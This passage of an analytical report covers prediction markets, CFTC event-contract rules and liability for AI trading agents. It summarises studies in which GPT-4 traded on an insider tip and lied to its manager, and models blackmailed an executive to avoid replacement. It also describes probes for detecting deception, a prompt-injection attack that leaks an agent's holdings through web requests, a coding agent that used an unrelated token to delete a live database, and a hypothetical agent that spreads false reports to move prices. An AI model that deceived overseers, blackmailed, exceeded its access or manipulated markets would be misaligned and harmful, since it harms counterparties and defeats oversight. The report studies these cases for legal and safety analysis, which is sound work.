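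If each wallet had placed one bet at a fair price, no more than about 53 of the 152 should have won. But the method may exaggerate the contrast. An account that loses has nothing to cash out, so a search for accounts that cashed out and vanished will tend to find winners. A fair test would count every new wallet that made a similar bet, including the losers. The study does not prove that any particular owner had inside information, though luck alone is unlikely to explain so many wins on military action.

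The clearest evidence that a bet revealed private information comes from the US strikes on Iran. Hours before the bombing began, one of these wallets bet that it would happen, and two other traders followed with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. So at least some observers noticed the signal in time to use it. Iran's government could have done the same, since anyone online could see the bet, but nobody has shown that it did.

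Even an unreliable signal can be valuable to a defender. For example, an air force might put the chance of an attack tonight at 5%, then see a large bet from a new wallet. If such a bet is 20 times as likely on a night with an attack as on a night without one, the chance rises to about 51%, which is enough to justify moving aircraft or waking crews. The bettor may have told nobody anything and staked only a few thousand dollars.

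### Routes that AI opens

In both federal cases, prosecutors accuse a person of reading private information and betting on it. Private information could also get into trades through AI agents, with less evidence that anyone intended it.

One danger is a work assistant that shares its memory with a trading agent. An employee might ask the assistant to summarise a meeting, and it saves a note that the company will announce a takeover on Thursday. That evening the employee asks the same system to look for underpriced contracts. It searches its notes, finds the takeover and buys. The employee may never learn why the trade looked good. No public case of this kind is known, but tests have documented the underlying weakness. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time, and ChatGPT 57% of the time, in settings where people would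 not. Those models are old, and better judgement in newer ones would reduce the problem, but giving the trading agent a separate memory and no access to work files is more dependable. Ordinary software can enforce that separation, and its logs could later help an honest owner show where the idea for a trade came from.

An AI provider has a wider view. Its servers handle questions from lawyers, bankers, officials and engineers, many of whom paste in confidential material, as Samsung engineers did with source code in 2023. One question about competition law reveals little. A sudden run of them about the same two companies, from the same city, might reveal a merger. A dishonest employee with access to the logs could bet on it, and so could an agent that the provider had allowed to read them. There is no documented case of anyone trading event contracts on chatbot users' queries. The charges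 against Spagnuolo are the nearest precedent, since the secret he allegedly used was a total of what millions of people had typed into a search box. (Bets by AI companies' staff on their own employers' products are a more direct form of the same abuse.)

The third possibility is that an agent infers a secret from public information, without any leak. It might combine flight records, job advertisements, road closures and social media posts. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that language models can infer personal details in this way. From people's Reddit comments, the best model guessed traits such as location and income with up to 85% accuracy, at about a hundredth of the cost of having people do the work. The study did not examine trading, and inferring the date of a military operation is a much harder task. This kind of inference is hard to object to as cheating, because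 the trader has breached no duty and anyone could have done the same research. But if the agent bets heavily, the price can still reveal its conclusion to people who could not have worked it out themselves.

### Apollo Research's simulated trader

A well-known early experiment tested whether a model would use a tip it had clearly been told not to use. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. They describe the results in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*.

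GPT-4's manager wrote that the firm was in trouble and needed better results, and GPT-4 searched for promising trades but found none. A colleague then sent it news of an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had already received messages saying that management did not accept insider trading. It could write out its reasoning in private before acting, and afterwards it had to explain the trade in a report to its manager.

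GPT-4 bought the shares in roughly three quarters of the runs. In about nine out of ten of those, it hid the real reason from its manager, usually by attributing the trade to market trends. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it mostly kept to the false explanation. It made the trade less often when the researchers reduced the pressure or forbade illegal acts more firmly.

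The experiment showed that a model could do this without anyone asking it to lie. It is much weaker evidence of how often a real trading agent would, because the researchers built one scenario to make the tip tempting, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Event contracts would make such a tip easier to exploit. A stock trader has to guess how far a merger will move the share price, while a contract on the merger itself pays a fixed $1 if the merger happens.

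Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) later reused the scenario in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* to look for ways of catching the lie. They ran it on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, and trained a probe, a simple statistical test on the numbers inside the model as it writes, to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers across this and other tests. This figure does not measure how often the model made the trade. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so an exchange that sees only a customer's orders could not use it.

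Anthropic tested a related form of misuse on 16 models in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In one scenario, a model learned from a company's email that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. As with Apollo's test, the designers left the model few good alternatives. The high rates show that the problem persisted in models after GPT-4, but blackmail to avoid replacement is a different temptation from a profitable trade. A useful test for late 2026 would be to give current models an ordinary trading task, plant a confidential fact among their files without drawing attention to it, and count how often they bet on it.

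### What a trading agent gives away

Information also leaks out of trading agents. Polymarket's public ledger can reveal more than an agent's positions if observers know its rule for sizing bets. Raven-Agent stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount, and rearranging that formula gives

p = q + 4 × (stake / W) × (1 − q)

An observer who sees an agent with $10,000 in its wallet put $326 into a contract at $0.31 can calculate that the agent estimates the event's probability at 40%. The observer thus learns the result of the agent's research without doing any. In practice, limits on position size and other adjustments would make this calculation less precise, but a long trading history would help the observer infer those adjustments.

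Copy traders exploit this by following successful wallets automatically. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective told Reuters that it saw clear signs of large traders and bots doing so, according to Landymore. Copying hurts an agent that has not finished buying. If it wants 1,000 contracts at $0.31 and copiers push the price to $0.35 after the first 300, the other 700 cost an extra $28, more than a third of the roughly $75 it expected to make after fees. Copiers take risks too, because the owner of a well-known wallet can get them to bid up the price and then sell to them from another wallet.

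An agent can hide its strategy by splitting its orders among several wallets and varying their size and timing. Insiders and wash traders use the same methods, so an honest agent that does this makes suspicious accounts harder to pick out. Kalshi has less of this problem because it does not publish traders' names, but traders there have to trust the exchange's staff and security.

The agent's instructions and records are also a weak point, because they may contain its estimates, its limits and the price at which it will give up on a position. A rival who knew that an agent automatically sells after a 20% loss could push the price of a thinly traded contract down to that level and buy from the agent cheaply. The AI provider usually receives all this text and could expose it by mistake. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a publicly accessible database belonging to the Chinese developer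 DeepSeek, with more than a million log entries, including users' chats.

Attackers can also try to make the agent reveal its own private information. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page telling the agent to open an address that ends with a list of its current holdings. Whoever runs the site at that address could then read the list in its access records. Even an agent that can only read the web is exposed, because requesting a page sends information to whoever runs the site. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security demonstrated a similar attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, in which a single email could make it send out internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

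A read-only trading agent therefore needs a further restriction. Its software can limit it to approved sites and block any web address the model wrote itself. This would slow the agent's research and make it miss some useful pages. The agent would also have to run its searches through a company that sees every query, and a burst of searches about one minister's resignation is a clue to what the agent is about to buy.

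## What CFTC rules forbid and require

The US Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces, sets standards that an exchange must meet when it lists an event contract. It also bans fraud, manipulation and the misuse of information by the people who trade the contract. Congress had written most of the relevant provisions by 2010, long before anyone could give an AI model a trading account.

### Which contracts an exchange may list

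A designated contract market can list a new contract without the CFTC's prior approval by certifying to the agency that the contract complies with the Commodity Exchange Act. It can usually open trading on the next business day.

By law, it may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". For contracts that settle in cash, CFTC guidance concentrates on the settlement source: whether it is reliable, public and prompt, and how easily someone could distort it. A contract on the national unemployment rate does well on this test, because the figure comes from a large survey that officials guard until its release. A contract on the highest reading from a single thermometer does badly. (Polymarket's Paris contracts were on its offshore platform, which does not apply the US standard.)

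The exchange is the first to judge whether its own contract is easy to manipulate, and it expects to earn fees on that contract. Kalshi listed contracts about Coinbase's earnings call, although the company's chief executive could decide their outcome with one sentence. Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer* notes that the CFTC issued an advisory on contracts that are easy to manipulate before it proposed new listing rules in June 2026.

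### The special rule

In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC an extra power, known as the special rule, to block event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity unlawful under federal or state law, if the agency finds them contrary to the public interest. The CFTC can also add similar activities to the list.

Much of the legal argument has been about the word "involve". In 2012 the CFTC banned election contracts on an exchange called Nadex, reasoning that buying one was a form of gambling and therefore gaming. In 2023 it likewise banned Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress. A federal judge overturned the Kalshi ban in September 2024. She pointed out that every event contract stakes money on an uncertain event, so all of them would count as gaming under the CFTC's reasoning.

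On December 4, 2026, the CFTC sided with the judge by approving a final rule that amends Regulation 40.11 and adds an Appendix F on how the CFTC will apply its tests. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a contract now involves a listed activity only if an occurrence within that activity determines the settlement. This matches the definition in the CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), which also gives examples of how to apply it.

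A contract on whether someone will commit murder involves unlawful activity, but one on whether a court will convict a fraudster does not, because a court's judgment is a lawful act. Similarly, a contract on a missile strike against Kyiv involves war, but one on the price of oil does not, no matter how much a war might affect the price.

The June proposal also covers contracts on outcomes that could come about in several ways. A contract on whether Nicolás Maduro would be out of office by a certain date involved assassination, since killing him could make it pay. The exchange could avoid this by counting only certain ways of leaving office, such as resignation or electoral defeat. By the same reasoning, a contract on whether Iran's uranium enrichment plants would still be working involved war.

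These examples are hard to reconcile with another in the same document. The CFTC treats a contract on how much oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz as outside the special rule because it measures commercial shipping. But a naval attack could stop the oil just as a bombing raid could stop the enrichment plants. An exchange could presumably avoid the special rule by replacing "Will the plant be working?" with a question about how much the plant ships.

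### The public-interest review

If a contract involves a listed activity, the CFTC's second step is to decide whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. The June proposal groups the general factors under three headings: how useful the price is as information, how far the contract threatens the integrity of the market, and whether the exchange can police it. Each activity also has further factors of its own. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) describes the final rule as similarly weighing hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation and inside information.

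Under the proposal, contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and games of pure chance were highly likely to fail the public interest test, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*. Sports contracts are much more likely to pass. The final rule distinguishes broad outcomes from individual actions during a game, which one player can more easily fix. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) similarly noted that the proposal left room for many sports contracts, though the CFTC was suspicious of easily manipulated ones.

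The CFTC must open a review within 10 days of a contract's listing and finish within 90 days of opening the review. In the June version, CFTC staff send the exchange a statement of concerns by day 15, the exchange replies by day 30, the staff may recommend a decision by day 60, and the exchange may answer by day 70. The CFTC can extend the review only if the exchange agrees. If it issues no order by day 90, the contract stays listed.

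The CFTC's review is too slow for short contracts. Suppose an exchange lists a contract on March 1 on whether a missile will hit a certain city by March 14. The CFTC could open its review as late as March 11, and its first statement of concerns would not be due until March 26. An order in June could only stop later contracts of the same kind. The CFTC can ask the exchange to suspend trading in the meantime, but it reads the statute as not requiring the exchange to comply. It accepts that some contracts will trade before it bans them, and it plans to review similar contracts together so that one order can cover many.

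In *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, Shaw (2026) argues that industry-friendly regulators are misapplying the Act and burdening themselves with unnecessary procedure. The CFTC argues that the exchange deserves a full hearing before a ban, because a ban destroys a market people may use for hedging. Congress set the 90-day limit, but the CFTC chose most of the intermediate steps, which take up time its staff could spend investigating.

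The final rule takes effect 60 days after it appears in the Federal Register, which means early February 2027 at the soonest.

### Contracts on AI progress

Most AI milestone contracts appear to fall outside the special rule. Gaming is the only listed activity that might cover an ordinary one. The June proposal defines gaming as an activity that participants typically engage in for recreation or to entertain others, that has rules, and that produces measurable results that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. Elections and the Nobel Prize don't meet this definition, so contracts on them are outside the special rule. If the final rule kept this definition, it gives the following results.

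| Contract | What decides it | Inside the special rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Release date of an AI model | A company's decision | No |
| Top place on a leaderboard ranked by users' votes | Votes comparing models' answers | No |
| Score on an automatically marked benchmark | The model's answers | Probably not, since the purpose is measurement |
| Winner of a chess match between AI models | Moves in a game | Probably, as gaming |
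| Theft of a model from its developer | A crime | Yes, as unlawful activity |
| AI-assisted attack that shuts down a power grid | A crime, and possibly terrorism | Yes |
| Whether a Taiwanese chip factory is still working at year end | Possibly a war | Yes, unless the terms exclude war |

The benchmark is the least certain case. The CFTC also asked for comments on an alternative definition of a game as an activity that is created by its own rules and whose participants decide the result and pursue goals that exist only within it. A leaderboard ranked by votes would still not be a game, because the voters are separate from the models they judge. But the rules of an automatically marked benchmark do create the activity, and the test-takers' answers alone determine the score. A developer wants a high score for commercial reasons, but a poker player who needs the money is still playing a game,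 and the CFTC would consider participants' goals only "in their capacity as participants".

Because these markets fall outside the special rule, an exchange can list them without risking a public-interest review, but the CFTC then loses the review in which it would weigh the dangers of manipulation and inside information. It can review a contract on a football score this way, but not one on a release date that a few executives control. The release-date contract is subject only to the general ban on contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation, and the exchange certifies its own compliance with that ban.

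### Fraud and misappropriated information

The most important restriction on traders is CFTC Rule 180.1, which forbids deceiving people in connection with a swap, a futures contract or a commodity sale. The CFTC adopted the rule in 2011 and modelled it closely on the main US rule against securities fraud.

Suppose an employee of a polling firm sees tomorrow's poll and buys contracts on which candidate will lead in it. The CFTC would have to prove several things to win an insider trading case against the employee under Rule 180.1.

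- The contract is one the rule covers. This is the point Van Dyke and Spagnuolo have both contested by arguing that their Polymarket bets were not swaps. The Act's definition of a swap includes a contract that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".
- The information was non-public and material, meaning that a reasonable trader would have thought it important. An unpublished poll easily qualifies here, since it decides the contract.
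- The employee owed somebody a duty to keep the information confidential or not to use it, and broke that duty. An employment agreement would normally create one.
- The employee deceived the person to whom they owed the duty. Here that is the polling firm, which trusted the employee with the figures, and not the stranger who sold the contracts.
- The employee acted with scienter, the legal term for intent or recklessness. Recklessness means far more than carelessness. The conduct must depart so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person didn't know what they were doing.

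The CFTC does not have to show that the trades moved the price.

Rule 180.1 also covers lies told to other traders. Someone who forges a minister's resignation letter to push up a contract's price has made a false statement about a material fact. Tampering with a thermometer to win a bet would probably count as a scheme to defraud. In the Coinbase case, by contrast, Armstrong said the words openly, and nothing suggests that he had bet on them.

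### Manipulation, wash trades and spoofing

Separate provisions ban manipulating a price, whether or not anyone lies. Courts have traditionally asked whether the accused could influence the price, whether the price was artificial, whether the accused caused the artificial price, and whether they intended to. It is hard to prove that an event contract's price was artificial. If someone pushes a contract from $0.50 to $0.70 the week before an election, the result does not show which price was right, because an event can happen or fail to happen whether its chance was 50% or 70%. Attempted manipulation is easier to prove because it requires only intent and an act toward carrying it out.

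The Act also bans wash trades and spoofing. Market makers legitimately cancel most of their orders when prices move, so a spoofer differs from them only in intending, when placing an order, to cancel it before it trades. Under CFTC guidance from 2013, recklessness is not enough to count as spoofing. Messages and trading patterns can help show what a person intended, but intent is harder to establish when software made the decision.

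Since 2010 the Act has also barred federal employees from using non-public information from their jobs to trade futures, options or swaps for personal gain. The STOCK Act of 2012 extended the ban to members of Congress and their staff. The ban also covers passing the information on so that others can trade, and knowingly trading on such a tip. Lawyers call this the "Eddie Murphy rule", after a 1983 film in which the villains try to trade on a stolen crop report. The rule is well suited to event contracts because governments decide many of the events. The main ban does not cover state and local officials or people who work for foreign governments.

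### Does Rule 180.1 fit event contracts?

Insider trading law developed in the stock market, where executives owe a duty to the shareholders they trade with. Event contracts have no shareholders, and commodity markets have long let people trade on what they know about their own business. A farmer with a poor harvest can buy wheat futures before telling anyone, and Rule 180.1 expressly does not create a general duty to disclose.

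The people who control an event can be the hardest to reach with a rule about misappropriation, even though they have the surest information. An employee who bets on their company's secret launch date has misused the company's information. But if the company itself places the bet, or its owner does with the company's approval, they haven't taken the information from anyone. The same is true of a singer who bets on the release date of their own album.

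The CFTC maintains that insider trading law applies to prediction markets. Its chairman, Selig (2026), attached a speech on this subject by his enforcement director to his April 2026 testimony to the House Agriculture Committee. The CFTC relies on misappropriation, as in its cases against Van Dyke and Spagnuolo. This approach works for soldiers and employees, who clearly owe duties to someone. It doesn't cover people who own the information they trade on, but an exchange's own rules can.

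### Enforcement so far

Mayer Brown's *The Odds Are In* (2026) links a February 2026 advisory from the CFTC's enforcement division to two disciplinary cases that Kalshi had just closed. In one, Kalshi fined a candidate for governor of California and banned him for five years because he had bet about $200 on his own candidacy. He had arguably stolen no one's information, but Kalshi's own rules forbid people to trade on outcomes they can influence.

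The other case concerned a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast, who had bet about $4,000 on contracts about his employer's channel. He won so often at long odds that Kalshi's surveillance flagged the account. Kalshi took back about $5,400 in profit, fined him $15,000 and suspended him for two years. With those amounts, a trader would come out ahead on average unless the chance of getting caught was above about 26%. That ignores the suspension and any government case, which are probably the bigger deterrents. In the advisory, the CFTC reminded traders that it can bring its own case after an exchange has disciplined someone.

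The employer checks that Kalshi announced in June would make such cases easier to spot. An exchange that knows where a customer works can block them from trading contracts about that company or watch their trades more closely. The checks would reveal little about an AI trader, because the form describes the account's owner. If a lawyer's agent finds a client's merger plans in shared files and bets on the deal, the form would list the lawyer's firm, which has no obvious connection to the contract.

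Monitoring the trades themselves might work better. An agent that places orders at regular intervals all night looks different from a person, and a sudden run of winning longshot bets is suspicious whether a person or an agent placed them. But investigators cannot tell from order data which model an agent uses or what it had read before it bought. For that, they would need the agent's logs from its owner or the AI provider.

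The CFTC has few people to do this work. Its staff fell from about 700 to about 550 in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its inspector general. In the same year it announced that Nasdaq's surveillance software would replace a system dating from the 1990s, which should automate more of the search for suspicious patterns. But the workload is growing quickly. Sports trading in December 2025 came to about $6 billion across 1.55 million customer accounts, according to figures in the final rule that Gayed cites, and volumes have grown many times over since. Some questions are also hard for a derivatives regulator to investigate. When the CFTC banned Kalshi's congressional contracts in 2023, it said it was not well suited to investigating elections.

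Much of the responsibility therefore falls on the exchanges. Kalshi has an incentive to catch cheats because they drive away other customers, but it also earns most of its fees from the heavy traders whose accounts most need watching.

### The reporting rule

On November 23, 2026, the CFTC approved a permanent system for collecting trading data. Exchanges had relied on no-action letters, in which CFTC staff promise not to recommend action against a company for not meeting certain requirements. Polymarket, Gemini, PredictIt and LedgerX received such letters on reporting and recordkeeping in December 2025, according to FinanceFeeds' *CFTC Issues Key No-Action Letters on Data Rules for Prediction Markets* (2025). By Gayed's count, the new rule ends nine years of these temporary arrangements.

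The rule covers certain fully collateralized contracts, in which each side puts up the most it could lose, as buyers on Kalshi ordinarily do. Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026) describes it as an alternative to the usual reporting framework. Event contracts move to the reporting system for futures on January 29, 2027, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). The requirement to identify traders has the longer, twelve-month timetable, so the CFTC may not have a full set of names and employers until late 2027 or later.

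The identity files could help the CFTC connect accounts across exchanges. Suppose one person runs two AI traders, one on Kalshi and one on Polymarket US, and they take opposite sides of related contracts to create false activity. Each exchange sees only half of the pattern, but the CFTC could match the owner's name. It could also search for employees who traded contracts about their own company.

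An owner's name does not show whether a person or a program chose the trade. Some futures exchanges already require each order to be marked as manual or automated, but that marker would not distinguish an AI trader from a simple market-making bot. A thousand customers running the same model with similar instructions would look like a thousand independent people in the identity files, even though one false web page could move all of them at once. To detect this risk in advance, regulators would need to know which model each account uses.

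### The retail-protection proposal

The CFTC issued a 226-page proposal on December 3, not yet in force, that mainly concerns how companies attract small traders. According to Gayed, it would limit advertising, undisclosed paid promotion by influencers, bonuses described as "risk-free", displaying prices as bookmakers' odds and funding accounts by credit card. The proposal also addresses direct clearing, where customers deal with a clearing house without a broker.

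Regulators would learn almost nothing from these limits about how an AI trader behaves, but the limits might matter more to people who buy one. A company selling a trading agent has a reason to pay influencers to show off its winning trades, and the published tests suggest that many buyers would lose money. Whether the proposal would cover such a company depends on how closely the company is tied to an exchange or broker.

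### Where the rules stop

The reporting rule applies to registered exchanges and does not cover Polymarket's global platform. In 2022 the CFTC fined Polymarket $1.4 million for offering unregistered contracts and required it to stop offering them to US customers. But a ban on US users works only as well as the checks that enforce it, and an AI trader can hold a digital wallet and send orders from a server in any country. US courts also have not settled how far the Act applies to foreign traders on a foreign platform, one of the issues in Spagnuolo's case. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* notes that later CFTC rules may address blockchain-based markets.

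Several US states argue that sports contracts are gambling and need a state licence. The CFTC replies that Congress gave it exclusive authority over derivatives on registered exchanges, and it has sued states to defend that position. A 2026 federal appeals court decision in Kalshi's dispute with New Jersey supports the CFTC, but The Defiant's *US Event-Contract Rules* (2026) describes the courts as split.

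The CFTC's position used to imply that if a contract on a football match is a swap, an ordinary casino bet might be one too, and the public may trade swaps only on registered exchanges. In October 2026 the CFTC published two measures to deal with this. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) explains that one removes licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and the other would add event contracts to it. The first took effect on publication, while the second is still a proposal. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports that the proposal is meant to put sports, politics and culture contracts outside the states' authority. Judges who read the statute differently may not accept it.

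Congress could settle the matter. In April 2026 eight senators, including Jeff Merkley of Oregon, asked the CFTC to ban contracts on elections, war, terrorism and sports, but the final rule rejects that approach. Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced a bill in March to keep sports bets and casino-style games off registered exchanges. It would remove most of Kalshi's volume but would not affect contracts on AI progress. A House bill from Ritchie Torres would bar federal officials from trading contracts on government decisions when they hold relevant non-public information. This overlaps with the Eddie Murphy rule, but prosecutors would not have to argue about what counts as a swap. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

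## Who answers for an AI agent's trades

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent $10,000 and access to a social media account, and tells it to make as much profit as possible. The agent buys 10,000 Yes contracts at $0.10 on whether an airline will file for bankruptcy this month. It then posts a false report that the airline has hired bankruptcy lawyers, and sells the contracts at $0.25 to people who believe the report. The agent makes about $1,300 after fees. The next day the price is back at $0.10, and the buyers have lost $1,500 on paper.

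A person who did this deliberately would break Rule 180.1, the CFTC's main rule against fraud. But the customer didn't ask for a false report or know about it. No US court appears to have ruled on a case like this.

### Why scienter is the hard part

Rule 180.1 requires scienter, meaning intent or recklessness. With an ordinary trading program, a court can look for scienter in the people who designed it. Michael Coscia, a futures trader convicted of spoofing in 2015, had hired a programmer to write his software. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted some orders to act as decoys, which helped prove his intent.

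In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, the court applied similar reasoning to a contract dispute. A program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the court asked what its programmer had known and believed when writing it. The trial judge observed that this approach might not suit an AI system that could be said to have a mind of its own.

In the airline case, nobody told the agent to publish a false report. The agent's log might show that the model had worked out that the report was false and would raise the price. The same reasoning in a human trader's notes would be strong evidence of fraud, but the law hasn't settled whether a model's text can count as somebody's state of mind. The text may also not accurately show what caused the action.

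Agents sometimes take harmful steps that nobody ordered. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from April 2026 at PocketOS, a small software company. A coding agent ran into a problem with its login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Like the trading agent, it had a task and the means to do damage.

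### The customer

The Commodity Exchange Act makes a person responsible for what an agent or "other person" does for them within the scope of the job. If the customer had hired a human trader who planted the report, the CFTC could treat the trader's fraud as the customer's own, even if the customer didn't know about it. But an "agent" in this legal sense is a person or a company, and courts generally treat software as a tool.

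Whether the law treats an AI agent as an employee or a tool makes a large difference to the result. When an employee commits fraud, the law can attribute both the act and the guilty knowledge to the employer. When a tool does something, the law may attribute the act to its owner, but the tool has no knowledge to attribute. The CFTC then has to prove that the customer using the agent had scienter.

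The customer's intent or recklessness would be easy to prove if the customer had told the agent to plant rumours, and fairly easy if the customer had seen it do so last week and left it running. A customer who had no warning is probably not reckless in the legal sense. Recklessness may become easier to prove as people learn more about how agents fail, but knowing that AI agents sometimes misbehave is different from knowing that this one was likely to spread a false report.

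The customer might even keep the profit. Courts can order people to give up the gains from a violation, and can sometimes recover money from an innocent person who holds it, but there may be no violation of Rule 180.1 if nobody had the required state of mind.

### The developer

One company may have trained the agent's model and another may have built the trading product around it. The Act makes people liable for wilfully helping with a violation or wilfully causing one, so both companies have a defence if they didn't know what the agent would do.

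The prosecution of Jitesh Thakkar shows how hard it can be to convict a developer over a customer's trading, even with conventional software. His company customised a trading program for Navinder Sarao, who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. The program included a function that kept orders at the back of the queue, where they were less likely to trade. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. A company that trains a general-purpose model is much further from any particular trade than Thakkar was, since he had built the function for one customer who used it to break the law.

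The company that built the trading product is more exposed to liability. If it sold the product after its tests showed the agent posting false reports to move prices, it could hardly claim ignorance. It may also be liable under consumer protection law, which doesn't generally require proof of intent. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that such liability extends to what autonomous agents do, while criminal hacking laws may not reach as far. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal consumer protection law. According to Brinsa, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors.

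In 2024, Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. He objected to punishing a developer for how other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. The two positions are compatible if the company that deploys an agent is responsible for it, but that would leave the model's developer largely free of liability. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that the remaining gaps in liability are most serious for model developers. The people who bought at $0.25 would also struggle to sue for negligence, because US courts often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses.

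### The broker and the exchange

A broker registered with the CFTC must diligently supervise how its staff and agents handle customers' accounts. The CFTC can punish a failure to supervise without proving scienter, so this duty is a more promising basis for a case than Rule 180.1. However, the duty covers the broker's own handling of the account. If the customer brought the AI agent and the broker only passed on the agent's orders, the broker could say that it saw an ordinary purchase and sale.

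A broker that supplies the agent is in a weaker position because the agent is part of its service. Public requires customers to approve fixed rules before an agent can trade, which would prevent the airline scheme, provided the rules cannot include posting online. Many Kalshi customers trade directly on the exchange, so no broker supervises their trades.

The exchange has a duty to monitor trading and enforce its own rules, and the CFTC can act against an exchange that does this badly. Private traders face a much stricter test if they want to recover losses from an exchange that failed to enforce its rules, because they must show that it acted in bad faith and that this caused their loss. In the airline case, the false report appeared on another company's website, and a gain of $1,300 might not trigger an alert. The exchange is therefore unlikely to be liable unless it received a clear warning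 and ignored it.

Each of the four could escape a fraud charge while the buyers still bear the loss. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at an October 2026 panel on autonomous AI said existing laws may not cover every risk.

### Three ways to assign responsibility

One answer is to treat the agent's acts, and any equivalent of knowledge it has, as the user's. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law should judge AI programs by objective standards, since they lack intentions, and hold the people and companies that use them responsible. A trader could not then escape liability by delegating the dishonest work to software.

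The objection is that this borrows a rule from employment without the conditions that make it fair. An employer can interview, train and supervise a trader, but a retail customer cannot inspect a model, and its provider may update it overnight. Treating the customer as a fraudster for something they could not foresee or prevent would be especially hard to justify in a criminal case.

A court could instead apply a negligence standard and ask whether the person took sensible care. It could look at what the agent was able to do, whether anyone tested it, who read its logs and how they responded to warnings. The customer in the example gave a trading program the ability to post in public, which it didn't need, so they might lose under this standard even if they were not reckless. This seems fairer, but nobody yet knows what ordinary care for a trading agent looks like. A large firm could produce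 extensive test results, while a customer who never opened the logs could say they had seen no warning. The court would have to count not reading the logs against the customer, because otherwise the rule would reward people for not checking.

Strict liability would avoid these arguments by making the owner or seller pay whenever the agent causes this kind of harm. It would also give them a reason to take precautions that a court might never think to ask about. But the payment has to account for schemes that go undetected. If the CFTC detects one such scheme in four, the payment for a $1,500 loss has to be $6,000 for the expected payment to equal the harm.

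Yesha Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, argues that none of the usual standards of fault works well for algorithmic trading, and that strict liability could deter useful traders. Strict liability could also punish honest mistakes, since an agent that repeats a false news story from a reputable site might cause the same loss as one that invented it. And a customer with a $10,000 account may be unable to pay for a mistake that costs others $100,000.

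A combination would probably work better than any one of these rules. The owner could be required to return the profit from an agent's deception regardless of fault, pay a penalty only for failing to take care, and face prosecution only for intent. Returning the profit is a mild burden because the owner has no good claim to money made by lying. Congress would probably have to change the law to let the CFTC apply this combination, because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that the securities provision on which Rule 180.1 is based requires scienter.

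*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Riedl, 2025) instead uses agency law to identify problems and software design to solve them. Much modern software has a client-server design, in which one program requests an action and another allows or rejects it. This can control an agent more firmly than legal rules control a person. For example, an exchange's server can reject every order above a limit, however persuasive the model's reasons. But the server cannot check whether the agent's posts on other sites are true, so to prevent false posts, the owner's software would also have to block the agent from posting.

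### What the exchanges' terms can add

Exchanges can assign some responsibility by contract without waiting for Congress. A US exchange must require traders to accept its jurisdiction before giving them access. Its disciplinary rules can also go further than federal fraud law, as when Kalshi punished a candidate for betting on himself.

Kalshi and Polymarket both let software place orders directly through an API. On Kalshi, the program signs its requests with a private key linked to an identified customer's account, while on Polymarket's global platform it signs orders with the key to a wallet. In both cases, the signature proves only that the signer had the key, not who the signer was.

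Kalshi's terms make customers responsible for activity on their accounts, and Polymarket's make users responsible for their wallets, so "the bot placed the order" is not an excuse. It is less clear whether the terms also cover what the same agent posts on a social network. An exchange could cover such posts with a rule that account owners forfeit any profit linked to a false statement by their software, whether or not they knew about the statement.

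Such a rule would be much easier to enforce on Kalshi, which knows its customers, than on Polymarket's global platform, where a banned user may open another wallet. Polymarket's 2024 toolkit for building AI agents included a notice that the platform's ban on US users covers trading through the API and agents developed by people in restricted countries. But a wallet's trading record does not show who wrote the software.

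### When an agent's seller must register

Registration matters because it gives the CFTC a company to inspect before anything goes wrong. A commodity trading adviser is someone in the business of advising others, for compensation or profit, on trading futures, swaps and similar contracts. The CFTC views event contracts as swaps, and under that view someone in the business of giving paid advice about them can qualify as a commodity trading adviser.

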